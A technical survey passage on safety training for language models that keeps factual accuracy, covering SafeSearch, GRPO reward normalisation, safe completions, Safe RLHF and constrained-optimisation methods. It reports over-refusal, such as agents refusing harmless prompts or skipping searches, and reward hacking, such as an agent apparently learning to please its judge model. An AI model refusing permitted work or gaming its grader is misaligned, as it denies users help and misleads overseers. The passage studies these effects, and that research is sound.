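*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) trained search agents this way. A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine, read the results and search again before it answers. The agents could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to three times per question. They were built on Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The pool held 79,168 question-and-answer pairs from TriviaQA (trivia questions) and HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs). It also held 12,204 harmful or adversarial prompts from WildTeaming, a collection of jailbreak attempts. For an ordinary question, the reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the answer key after normalisation and 0 otherwise, with 0.1 deducted for bad formatting.

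For a safety prompt, a judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, labelled the final response safe or unsafe and gave each safe response a helpfulness score $H$ from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4 (a full and detailed answer). A well-formatted response then earned

$$r_{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} H & \text{if safe} \\ -1.5 & \text{if unsafe} \end{cases}$$

The judge also graded the agent's search queries. A safe query scored 1 and an unsafe one −3.5, discounted by 10% for each later query. Zhan and colleagues multiplied this query reward by 0.01, added it to the final reward and multiplied the sum by 0.5, so an unsafe first query lowered the total by less than 0.02. A bare refusal therefore received about 0.5, a fully helpful safe response 2 and an unsafe response −0.75, compared with 1 for a correct trivia answer.

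The table compares three versions of each agent: one with no fine-tuning, one trained only on the questions ("utility-only"), and one trained on the mixed pool. Zhan and colleagues used PPO for this training. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of harmful prompts that led to a harmful response in each of three test sets. RRB is the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark. The last three columns give exact-match accuracy. None of the training data came from Bamboogle, a set of 125 hard questions.

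| Agent | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, no fine-tuning | 29.8 | 31.3 | 87.0 | 31.4 | 16.7 | 26.1 |
| 3B, utility-only | 51.4 | 63.5 | 88.6 | 49.5 | 34.7 | 28.5 |
| 3B, SafeSearch | 14.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 | 49.0 | 33.4 | 29.9 |
| 7B, no fine-tuning | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 45.5 | 28.1 | 30.7 |
| 7B, utility-only | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 | 54.9 | 38.3 | 38.7 |
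| 7B, SafeSearch | 6.7 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 54.9 | 39.8 | 40.8 |

Zhan and colleagues claim in the abstract that harmfulness fell by over 90% on the 7B model while accuracy stayed comparable to that of the utility-only agent. The accuracy claim holds, as the largest loss in the table is 1.3 points, for the 3B model on HotpotQA, and the gains on Bamboogle amount to two or three questions. The harm claim holds only on StrongREJECT. Relative to the utility-only agent, the 7B model's harmful responses fell by 79% on RRB, 91% on StrongREJECT and 82% on WildTeaming, an average of 84%. Relative to the agent with no fine-tuning, the average fall was 82%. For the 3B model, the average fall was 64% relative to the utility-only agent. Zhan and colleagues also describe a GRPO version of the method, and they don't specify in the abstract which algorithm produced the 90% figure.

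SafeSearch raised all six accuracy scores by between 4 and 18 points compared with the agents that had no fine-tuning. Some of that gain may come from formatting, since exact match gives no credit for a correct answer that is worded differently. The gains could also hide losses, because the agents were learning to search and to be safe at the same time, and Zhan and colleagues report no preservation rate.

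The experiments also leave open how much the correctness reward contributed, because no version of the agent trained on the safety prompts alone. The ablations remove parts of the safety reward instead. For the 7B model, averaged over the three sets of harmful prompts:

| Safety reward | Harmful responses | Helpfulness of safe responses | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
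| Full | 8.5% | 2.66 | 54.9 | 39.8 | 40.8 |
| No query reward | 14.5% | 2.48 | 54.7 | 37.7 | 37.3 |
| No helpfulness score | 7.4% | 1.99 | 54.5 | 38.5 | 37.6 |
| Neither | 4.5% | 1.89 | 54.6 | 37.0 | 32.3 |

With neither term, the agent became very safe, mostly by refusing and not searching. It searched on 1.4% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 68.6% for the utility-only agent. Its TriviaQA accuracy barely changed, but its Bamboogle accuracy was 6.4 points below the utility-only agent's. This difference is only eight questions, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the habit of not searching may have spread to ordinary questions, and the correctness reward prevented this mainly on the kinds of question it covered.

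The results on over-refusal were worse. On 300 prompts from the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, the utility-only agent refused 1.0%, the agent with no fine-tuning 5.4% and SafeSearch 12.1%. Without the helpfulness score, SafeSearch refused 27.3%. Zhan and colleagues argue that some of SafeSearch's refusals were reasonable responses to ambiguous prompts, and they quote one that offered safe alternatives. Still, over-refusal rose even with 79,000 trivia questions in the training data.

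### When a correctness reward takes effect

Under GRPO, the effect of a correctness reward depends on how often the model is already right. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and seven answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.875 \times 0.125} \approx 0.331$. The wrong answer gets an advantage of $(0 - 0.875)/0.331 \approx -2.65$, and each right one gets $(1 - 0.875)/0.331 \approx +0.38$. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

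| Correct out of 8 | Each right answer | Each wrong answer | Average push toward the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column treats the question as a single choice between right and wrong, with probability $p$ of being right. Raising the log-odds of the right answer by a small amount raises the log-probability of a right sample in proportion to $1-p$ and lowers that of a wrong sample in proportion to $p$. With seven right samples, the gradient on the log-odds is $7 \times 0.378 \times (1-p) + 2.646 \times p$. Since $7 \times 0.378 = 2.646$, the gradient is 2.646 for any $p$, or 0.33 per sample, which is the standard deviation of the rewards.

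The reward therefore protects a correct answer only once the model has begun to get it wrong. If the model is right 99% of the time, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a wrong answer, and the other groups contribute nothing. If it is right 90% of the time, 57% of groups contain one. This is early enough to be useful, because the right answer is still by far the most likely one, and a test that takes the model's most likely answer would show no loss yet. However, the table is symmetric, so once safety training has pushed a right answer down to 1%, the model rarely produces it and GRPO rarely has anything to reinforce.

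Common ways of choosing training questions weaken this protection. *JT-Safe* (2025) describes a pool that keeps only problems the model solves some of the time, and *SAVeR²* draws its reasoning problems from a middle range of difficulty. Both choices save computation, since questions the model always gets right teach it nothing at the start. But safety training could also destroy those correct answers, and questions outside the pool can't help restore them. A trainer who wants to preserve these answers could keep a sample of the questions, though many groups would then contribute nothing to training.

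GRPO's normalisation can also exaggerate small differences in reward. In SafeSearch's reward for ordinary questions, a correct answer in the wrong format earns 0.9. If the other seven answers in a group of eight are correct and well formatted, this one gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been wrong.

### What sets the balance between safety and accuracy

Trainers might expect to control the balance by multiplying one reward by a constant. Under GRPO this does nothing. If every reward for a safety prompt is $c$ times as large, with $c > 0$, the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor:

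$$\frac{c\,r_i - c\,\text{mean}(r)}{c\,\text{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

SafeSearch multiplies the whole safety reward by 0.5. This factor affects training with PPO but cancels in GRPO, which normalises rewards within each prompt's group. The 0.01 factor on the query reward does not cancel, because it changes the size of that reward relative to the rest of the safety reward.

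Under GRPO, the mixing proportion largely sets the balance between correctness and safety. In SafeSearch's pool, about 87 of every 100 prompts were ordinary questions. The effective proportion also depends on how many prompts contribute to an update, since a prompt contributes only when its sampled answers receive different rewards. If the model answers each of the 87 questions correctly 99% of the time, only about seven of them contribute to an average update. At 90%, about 50 do. Safety prompts with a graded helpfulness score produce fewer ties, so most of the 13 contribute throughout. As the model gets more answers wrong, the balance therefore shifts toward correctness without any change by the trainer.

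Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In these versions, doubling a reward doubles its advantages, so a multiplier works. Omitting the division also weakens protection for questions the model has only just begun to get wrong. A question with seven right answers out of eight gets 44% of the push that an evenly split question gets, compared with 66% when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

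Few developers publish the proportion of safety prompts in their training mixture. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a fixed weight of 5% for safety prompts in the reinforcement learning mixture for Beam, a large language model. These prompts include harmless and borderline requests as well as harmful ones, so that over-refusal also lowers the reward. When the developers increased the size of the safety-trained model from 100 to 501 billion parameters and kept the same data and recipe, over-refusals fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests dropped by 3.1%.

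NVIDIA's developers argue that mixing tasks during training helps preserve a model's capabilities. They used to train for different tasks in separate stages, which they say often degrades some capabilities. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes training on all the tasks at once as more stable and less prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the full mixture lets every task inform every update and helps prevent regressions. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a single stage covered safety along with mathematics, programming, science and questions about long documents. The published evidence is that many benchmark scores rose steadily during training on the mixture, which doesn't isolate the effect of the safety prompts. Nemotron 3 Super also still went through a later, separate stage of training on human preferences.

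### Helpfulness rewards do not check correctness

Many safety methods reward helpfulness, which is easy to mistake for a target for preserving correct answers. OpenAI's safe completions are the best-known example. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model to either comply or refuse makes it depend too heavily on the apparent intent of the request. OpenAI's o3, trained this way, gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a more suspicious request for the same information.

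Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the response. One reward model scores safety, $s$, from 0 to 1, another scores helpfulness, $h$, from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A detailed but clearly dangerous answer has $s = 0$ and earns no reward. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, because $h$ is low. Safe general guidance might have $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, so it earns more than either.

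Neither factor compares the response with a reference answer. If a user asks for the half-life of plutonium-239, which is about 24,000 years, a clear, confident reply of 2,400 years is just as safe as the correct answer, and a reward model that hasn't learned the figure will score it as just as helpful. A capable grader will penalise the errors it can detect, so helpfulness scores partly reflect correctness, but errors outside the grader's knowledge can still be rewarded.

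A model can also earn helpfulness rewards without answering. Yuan and colleagues count constructive alternatives and well-reasoned refusals as indirect help. Concrete alternatives can earn a 3 on their four-point evaluation scale, which SafeSearch also uses for its reward. A model that mistakes a harmless chemistry question for a dangerous one and politely offers safer topics could score well on this scale, while exact match would give it zero.

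To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. Human reviewers compared them on 2,000 prompts related to illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's more helpful 30% of the time. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some harmless ones, the two models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on the four-point scale. These results are relevant to over-refusal because a model withholds less when it explains what it safely can. The main experiments did not measure grounded accuracy, so they can't show whether the model kept its correct answers.

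SafeSearch used both kinds of reward, and changing the judge affected them differently. GPT-OSS-20B scored helpfulness in both training and the main evaluation, where the 7B SafeSearch agent scored 2.76 on RRB and the utility-only agent scored 2.55. When Zhan and colleagues regraded the agents with Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with human safety labels more often, SafeSearch scored 2.27 and the utility-only agent scored 2.38. The helpfulness gain also disappeared on StrongREJECT. The agent may have learned to write answers that GPT-OSS-20B scores highly. Harmful responses still fell by 79% to 85% under the new judge, and the exact-match scores do not depend on a judge.

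Other methods reward helpfulness in similar ways. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores responses to harmless prompts with a general preference model, which measures task completion and non-refusal. The safety reward that *AlphaAlign* (2025) describes as verifiable checks whether the model's response fits the prompt's label as harmful or harmless. The method scores the quality of a response by its helpfulness relative to other responses in the group.

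### Other methods that reward correctness

Several recent methods reward correct answers during safety training. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes both images and text and is trained in two stages, first on general ability and then on safety, values and general ability together. General ability comes first because models tended to forget safety when later trained on harder tasks. In a further stage, the model earns a reward on general questions for matching the reference answer, slightly reduced for long responses, while separate judge models grade safety and values.

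The same project trained a judge for knowledge questions to penalise lucky guesses. The judge rates an answer as good only if it is both correct and confident, meaning that repeated samples agree. This should discourage bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. But it could harm preservation, because a correct answer that safety training has made less stable would count as a bad example when it needs reinforcing.

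When no answer key exists, JT-Safe's developers use a language model to judge correctness and trace factual claims to their sources in the training data. The successor, *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026), uses GRPO with rewards for safety, format, helpfulness and factual accuracy. It estimates factual accuracy by comparing the response with retrieved evidence. The training also periodically replaces the reference model with a newer version, so any penalty on distance from the reference limits only recent drift. Keeping older answers therefore depends more on the factual reward.

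Reference answers can also discourage unnecessary refusal. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines safety questions about images. One reward scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals, so the model refused too often. A second reward added keyword matching against reference answers, so the model could no longer score well just by refusing, although this reward didn't check whether the model had based its answer on the image. Trainers also use correctness rewards to teach models to abstain, as in TruthRL and Binary RAR, and to reduce sycophancy.

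### Safety training without a correctness reward

Reinforcement learning sometimes preserves average accuracy even when no reward measures correctness. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained two reasoning models on the prompts from STAR-1, using a general preference model as the only source of reward. Their algorithm, REINFORCE++, includes a KL penalty. On AttaQ, a test of harmlessness scored from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.73 to 0.81. Across four mathematics and science tests, the two models' accuracy changed by between -1.2 and +3.5 points.

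Jia and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for preserving accuracy, but the choice of data mattered at least as much. Supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 also changed accuracy very little, by between −1.7 and +2.0 points, while supervised fine-tuning on R2D-R1 lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME24 score from 74.2% to 60.1%. Reinforcement learning avoids some of this risk because the model trains on its own responses, as it does in ThinkSafe.

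In a more extreme example, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward from a safety classifier alone, and the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing very often. Its scores on competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science did not noticeably change, though it did slightly worse on a test of open-ended requests. A second reward that also penalised excessive refusal raised safety from about 60% to over 97% without this damage.

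These results make it harder to attribute SafeSearch's steady accuracy to its correctness reward, since training on safety prompts alone might also have preserved average accuracy. A fair test would train the same model on the same safety prompts with and without the correctness reward, then compare individual answers. It should include factual questions on sensitive subjects, because a model that refuses too often can still do well on competition mathematics, where few problems resemble harmful requests.

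## Setting a floor under accuracy with constrained optimisation

An accuracy floor limits how far accuracy can fall during safety training, which a correctness reward does not. Trainers usually enforce such limits with the Lagrangian method, which turns a limit into a weight and adjusts that weight during training.

### How the multiplier works

Let $S(\theta)$ be the model's safety score, $A(\theta)$ its accuracy and $A_{\min}$ the floor. The method combines them into one quantity:

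$$L(\theta, \lambda) = S(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(A(\theta) - A_{\min}\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, and it is never negative. Training alternates between two updates. One changes the model to raise $L$ while $\lambda$ stays fixed, as in an ordinary weighted sum. The other changes the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(A_{\min} - A(\theta))\}$$

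where $\eta$ is a step size. While accuracy is below the floor, $\lambda$ rises and correct answers count for more in the next update of the model. While accuracy is above the floor, $\lambda$ falls, possibly to zero, and training concentrates on safety. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) adds this rule to GRPO, with a target for the average reward in place of $A_{\min}$.

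Suppose the reference model's accuracy is 80% and the tolerance is one point, so the floor is 79%. The model is now at 76%, a shortfall of 0.03. With a step size of 10, the multiplier rises by 0.3. If the multiplier was 1.0 before, it is now 1.3, and a point of accuracy counts as much as 1.3 points of safety. The later rows assume accuracy then recovers.

| Update | Accuracy | Shortfall | Change in λ | λ afterwards |
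|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 0.030 | +0.30 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 77.0% | 0.020 | +0.20 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 80.5% | −0.015 | −0.15 | 1.35 |

At the third update accuracy is back at the floor, but the multiplier is at its highest because it has added up all the earlier shortfalls, so accuracy then overshoots. Accuracy and the multiplier can keep oscillating like this. The guarantees for the basic method apply to the average over training, which is of little use to a developer who has to release a single model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update to make the final model converge as well.

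The updates are in effect a search for the right weight on the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows the effect of setting this weight too low or too high. The method samples several responses to a prompt and picks the one with the highest helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harmfulness. When $\lambda$ was below a certain value, the chosen responses broke the limit on harm, and when it was above that value, they kept to the limit but were less helpful than it allowed.

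An accuracy floor also needs a good measurement of accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on a batch of 100 questions has a standard error of four percentage points. With a step size of 10, an error of that size would move the multiplier by 0.4 even if the model had not changed. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 6,400 questions, so a trainer would have to average over many batches or use a much smaller step.

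*Safety as a Budget* (2026) found two further faults when it combined a limit on harm with GRPO in models that take images and text. The scorer's bias determined whether the multiplier rose or fell, and GRPO's normalisation cancelled the multiplier before it reached the gradient, as it does any constant factor. The paper fixed these faults by calibrating the scorer on a few hundred labelled responses and applying the multiplier after normalising. Harmful responses on held-out prompts fell from 8.9% under standard GRPO to 4.8%. An accuracy floor could fail in the same two ways. For example, if a lenient marking program scores 77% accuracy as 80%, the multiplier stays at zero while the model loses correct answers.

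### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, is the best-known use of the Lagrangian method in language models, and applied it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To produce the data, crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Agreement between crowdworkers was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

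From these data Dai and colleagues trained a reward model $R$, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model $C$, which is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. A thorough reply to "How to become a serial killer" would get a higher reward than a refusal and also a higher cost. They would have liked every response to have a cost of zero or less, but found this impractical with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average:

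$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0$$

The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. It was 3 in the last two of the three training rounds, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

Each PPO update put weight $1/(1+\lambda)$ on helpfulness and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on avoiding harm. At λ = 1 the two count equally, and at λ = 4 avoiding harm gets 80% of the weight. The multiplier λ then rose or fell according to a moving average of the cost. The training also included a KL penalty and, following InstructGPT, a supervised term. Because LLaMA's pretraining data were not available, this term used instruction-following examples instead.

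After three rounds of Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B's share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the model more helpful, by 364 Elo points. Dai and colleagues compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. The moderate weights (1 and 2) improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did.

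### Later variants

Safe RLHF judges whether the model is within the limit from a sample of responses, and a sample can look safer than the model is. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore train under a pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. They then test the finished model on held-out prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

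$$U = \bar{Z} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average over $m$ responses, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $t$ a value from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" in place of a model. For example, 400 responses with an average cost of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 give a 95% bound of about +0.02, so the model fails. The same figures from 1,600 responses give −0.04, and it passes.

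The final test, an after-the-fact check, could work equally well for an accuracy floor. The model in the earlier 1,000-question example has a measured accuracy loss of exactly one point, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.7 points. A developer who tolerates a loss of only one point would therefore have to reject the model or test it on more questions.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the moving multiplier with a fixed one. Their objective is

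$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\{\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\; 0\}$$

where $d$ is now the highest average cost allowed. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows in proportion to any excess. A short argument shows why a large enough $\lambda$ works. Let rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The best model under this objective must score at least as high as the best model that respects the limit, which pays no penalty. Breaking the limit can gain at most $R_{\max}$ in reward, so $\lambda$ times the excess cannot be more than $R_{\max}$, and the excess cannot be more than $R_{\max}/\lambda$. If the reward runs from 0 to 1 and the developer will accept an excess of 0.01, $\lambda$ has to be 100. In practice Pandit and colleagues use a moderate value and do not compute $R_{\max}$, and the argument assumes that training finds the best model, so it gives a reason to expect the limit to hold more than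 a guarantee that it will.

They also criticise how Safe RLHF measures harm. Five responses to a prompt give ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels, and a harmless response can get a positive cost because another was safer. They found that Safe RLHF's cost model also reacted to words such as "dangerous". It scored a reply that advised calling a locksmith at 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while their own classifier scored it at 0.05. Under a constraint, errors like this push the model away from accurate replies about locks or chemicals that the cost model wrongly scores as harmful.

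Safe RLHF also needs a lot of memory, because it trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) train only two models in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. They first train a model with DPO on helpfulness preferences. This model serves as the reward model, because differences in reward can be computed from its probabilities using the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty. They then train a second model on harm preferences, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and adjust $\lambda$ between rounds.

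### The constraint is on harm

All of these methods limit harm and maximise helpfulness as people rate it, but neither the limit nor the objective includes correctness. As with OpenAI's safe completions, a harmless wrong answer can get a high reward if the raters miss the error. Dai and colleagues also used GPT-4 to judge helpfulness. Its instructions listed accurate information as one of nine factors, alongside politeness and user engagement, and included no reference answers.

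The limit on harm also lowers accuracy when the two conflict. If the model can stay within the limit only by losing 20 points of accuracy, the multiplier rises until the model loses them. The KL penalty and the supervised term may slow the drop in accuracy, but neither bounds it.

Niu and colleagues, who developed the competing null-space method, reran Safe RLHF with its official scripts and measured accuracy. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful response, averaged over their seven safety tests. All figures are percentages.

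| Test | Llama3-8B, before | After Safe RLHF | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.44 | 51.71 | 81.65 | 75.28 |
| MATH | 27.55 | 13.20 | 74.80 | 44.63 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.79 | 58.91 | 71.71 | 70.77 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 23.18 | 15.50 | 27.72 | 18.67 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.37 | 8.96 | 24.07 | 21.84 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 96.15 | 52.55 | 94.35 | 57.02 |
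| Attack success | 7.7 | 20.2 | 10.7 | 17.7 |

The Qwen model kept at most 60% of its correct answers on MATH. But the rerun may represent Safe RLHF poorly. Attack success rose on all seven safety tests for Llama and on five of seven for Qwen, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares responses to everyday instructions, fell by about 40 points. Safe RLHF is designed to limit harm and maximise helpfulness, so worse results on both suggest that something went wrong in the training. The scripts' settings suited Alpaca-7B in 2023 but may not have suited newer models that had already had safety training. The results show that nothing in Safe RLHF prevents a large loss of accuracy, but they are weak evidence of how much a well-run version would lose.

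Two other constrained methods in the same comparison, MoCAN and PeCAN, compute the best multiplier before training the final model. MoCAN preserved accuracy almost perfectly, with Llama at 74.98% on GSM8K, but hardly changed average attack success. PeCAN cut average attack success on Llama from 7.7% to 4.6%, but the model's GSM8K score fell by 16 points.

### Limiting how many answers get worse

A model can satisfy a limit on average loss and still have an unacceptable loss on some examples. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove this by construction in *Beyond Average Safety*. Let $\mu$ be the largest average loss allowed and $\tau$ the largest acceptable loss on a single example. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples have a loss slightly above $\tau$ and the rest have zero loss, the average is slightly above $\alpha\tau$. So whenever $\alpha\tau$ is less than $\mu$, the model can satisfy the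 limit while a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples are unacceptable.

The proof applies to correct answers too. If the loss on each question is the rise in the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, a loss of 0.693 halves that probability. Even a limit of 0.05 on the average loss therefore allows 72 out of 1,000 correct answers to lose half their probability. The proof also assumes that no example improves. When some do, an ordinary average counts their gains as negative losses, so the model can harm even more answers within the same limit.

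Entesari and Fazlyab instead use a chance constraint, which limits the number of examples that get much worse:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta\ell_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

Here $\Delta\ell_i$ is the rise in loss on example $i$ since the reference model, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the rise is greater than $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. A count has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a ramp, $\max\{1 + \beta(\Delta\ell_i - \tau),\, 0\}$, which is never smaller than the count. In their main experiments, τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. With these values, the ramp equals ten times the rise in loss, or zero if the loss fell. The training constraint therefore limits the average rise to 0.005 per example, counting decreases as zero. When this constraint is met, the loss rises by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of examples.

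At every step, the method uses a formula to find the smallest change to the task gradient that keeps the model from approaching the limit too fast. If the gradient is already acceptable, the formula leaves it unchanged. This enforces the limit without a multiplier that builds up over time. The guarantee is exact only when the method computes the constraint on all the examples, but in practice it estimates the constraint from small batches.

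Entesari and Fazlyab aimed to protect safety behavior while training for a task, which is the reverse of protecting answers during safety training. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) also aims to protect safety during task training. Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three models on 5,000 safe responses, then on task data mixed heavily with harmful examples. The table gives the results for GSM8K. "Harm" is the percentage of 700 harmful prompts that drew a harmful response.

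| Model | After safety training: harm | Accuracy | Then plain task training: harm | Accuracy | Then with chance constraint: harm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0 | 17.0 | 63.7 | 63.3 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6 | 25.0 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 54.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6 | 17.5 | 89.4 | 35.5 | 79.4 | 26.8 |

The constraint kept the rate of harmful responses within about a percentage point of its starting level, whether that level was good or poor. The Llama model's was poor, with harmful responses 55.3% of the time before its safety training.

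That safety training, which did nothing to protect accuracy, also made the models less accurate. On 200 GSM8K questions, Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 28.0% to 17.0% and Qwen-3.5-9B's from 38.0% to 25.0%. Llama's fell by only one percentage point, but its accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 99.5% to 83.0%.

Reversed, the chance constraint would nearly set a floor under the preservation rate. The trainer would collect questions that the reference model answers correctly and require that the loss rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the correct answers. A rise of 0.1 leaves an answer with about 90% of its former probability. An answer that started with a probability of at least 56% would therefore keep more than half and remain the model's most likely answer, so at least 95% of such answers would survive. The model in the 1,000-question example, which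 lost 7.5% of its correct answers, would fail this test if those answers had started at 56% or higher. The protection would cover only the questions in the constraint and work best for short answers with one standard wording.

### Maximising safety above an accuracy floor

Very little published work maximises safety subject to a floor on accuracy itself. Niu and colleagues formulate this exact problem, including the tolerance, but they enforce the floor by projecting the safety updates rather than adjusting a multiplier. Sun and colleagues also use projection, but they constrain the loss on general data instead of accuracy.

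The closest case concerns steering vectors, which change a model's behavior by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations, leaving its weights unchanged. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) trains such vectors for safety under two limits, one on how much of the intended steering effect is lost and one on refusals of harmless prompts. In a run on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, making the model refuse harmful prompts at first also made it refuse harmless ones. The multiplier for false refusals rose and corrected this over the first 150 steps. By the end, training had pushed safety about as far as the two limits allowed. An accuracy floor should behave the same way, although neither of these limits measures correct answers.

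Some methods for unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular data, use similar constraints. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) maximises forgetting subject to a limit on the loss over data the model should retain. If the forgotten data were dangerous and the retained data were questions with known answers, this limit would in effect be an accuracy floor, with loss as the substitute for accuracy. *SAUL* (2026) puts the constraint on forgetting instead. Once the model has forgotten enough, the constraint's multiplier can fall to zero, and training then works only on preserving the rest. Safety training could similarly set a sufficient level of safety and maximise correct answers from there. Safe RLHF already has this structure, but it maximises rated helpfulness instead of correctness. Such a design would favour accuracy at every step, but it would not limit how much accuracy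 the model loses overall.

Algorithms that can enforce a true floor already exist. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) maximises one objective while enforcing lower bounds on others, though it applies this to rated preferences. The GRPO method in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* accepts any reward as its main objective and any other as a constraint. A trainer could make safety the main objective and require accuracy to stay no more than one point below the reference model's. Because the method normalises each objective separately before applying the multipliers, normalisation would not cancel the weight on correctness.

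Even then, the multiplier could not restore a correct answer that the model no longer produces, because GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. The multiplier would keep rising, and the extra weight would go to questions the model still sometimes gets right. Average accuracy could then return to the floor without the model recovering the lost answers. A trainer could reduce this risk by starting with the multiplier well above zero, so that correct answers are protected before any are lost.

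## Removing the part of a safety update that harms answers

In gradient projection, the trainer estimates at each step how the safety update would affect correct answers and removes the part that would harm them before changing the weights. A Lagrange multiplier acts later, after the model has already lost accuracy.

### How two gradients conflict

Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety objective and $g_r$ the gradient of the correctness objective, such as the average reward on questions with known answers. Each gradient points in the direction that raises its own objective fastest. To first order, a safety step of size $\eta$ changes the correctness objective by

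$$\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r \rangle$$

where the inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. If it is positive, the safety step also improves the answers. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the answers get worse. Take a model with only two weights, a safety gradient of (1, −3) and a correctness gradient of (1, 1). The inner product is 1 − 3 = −2, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the correctness objective by about 0.02.

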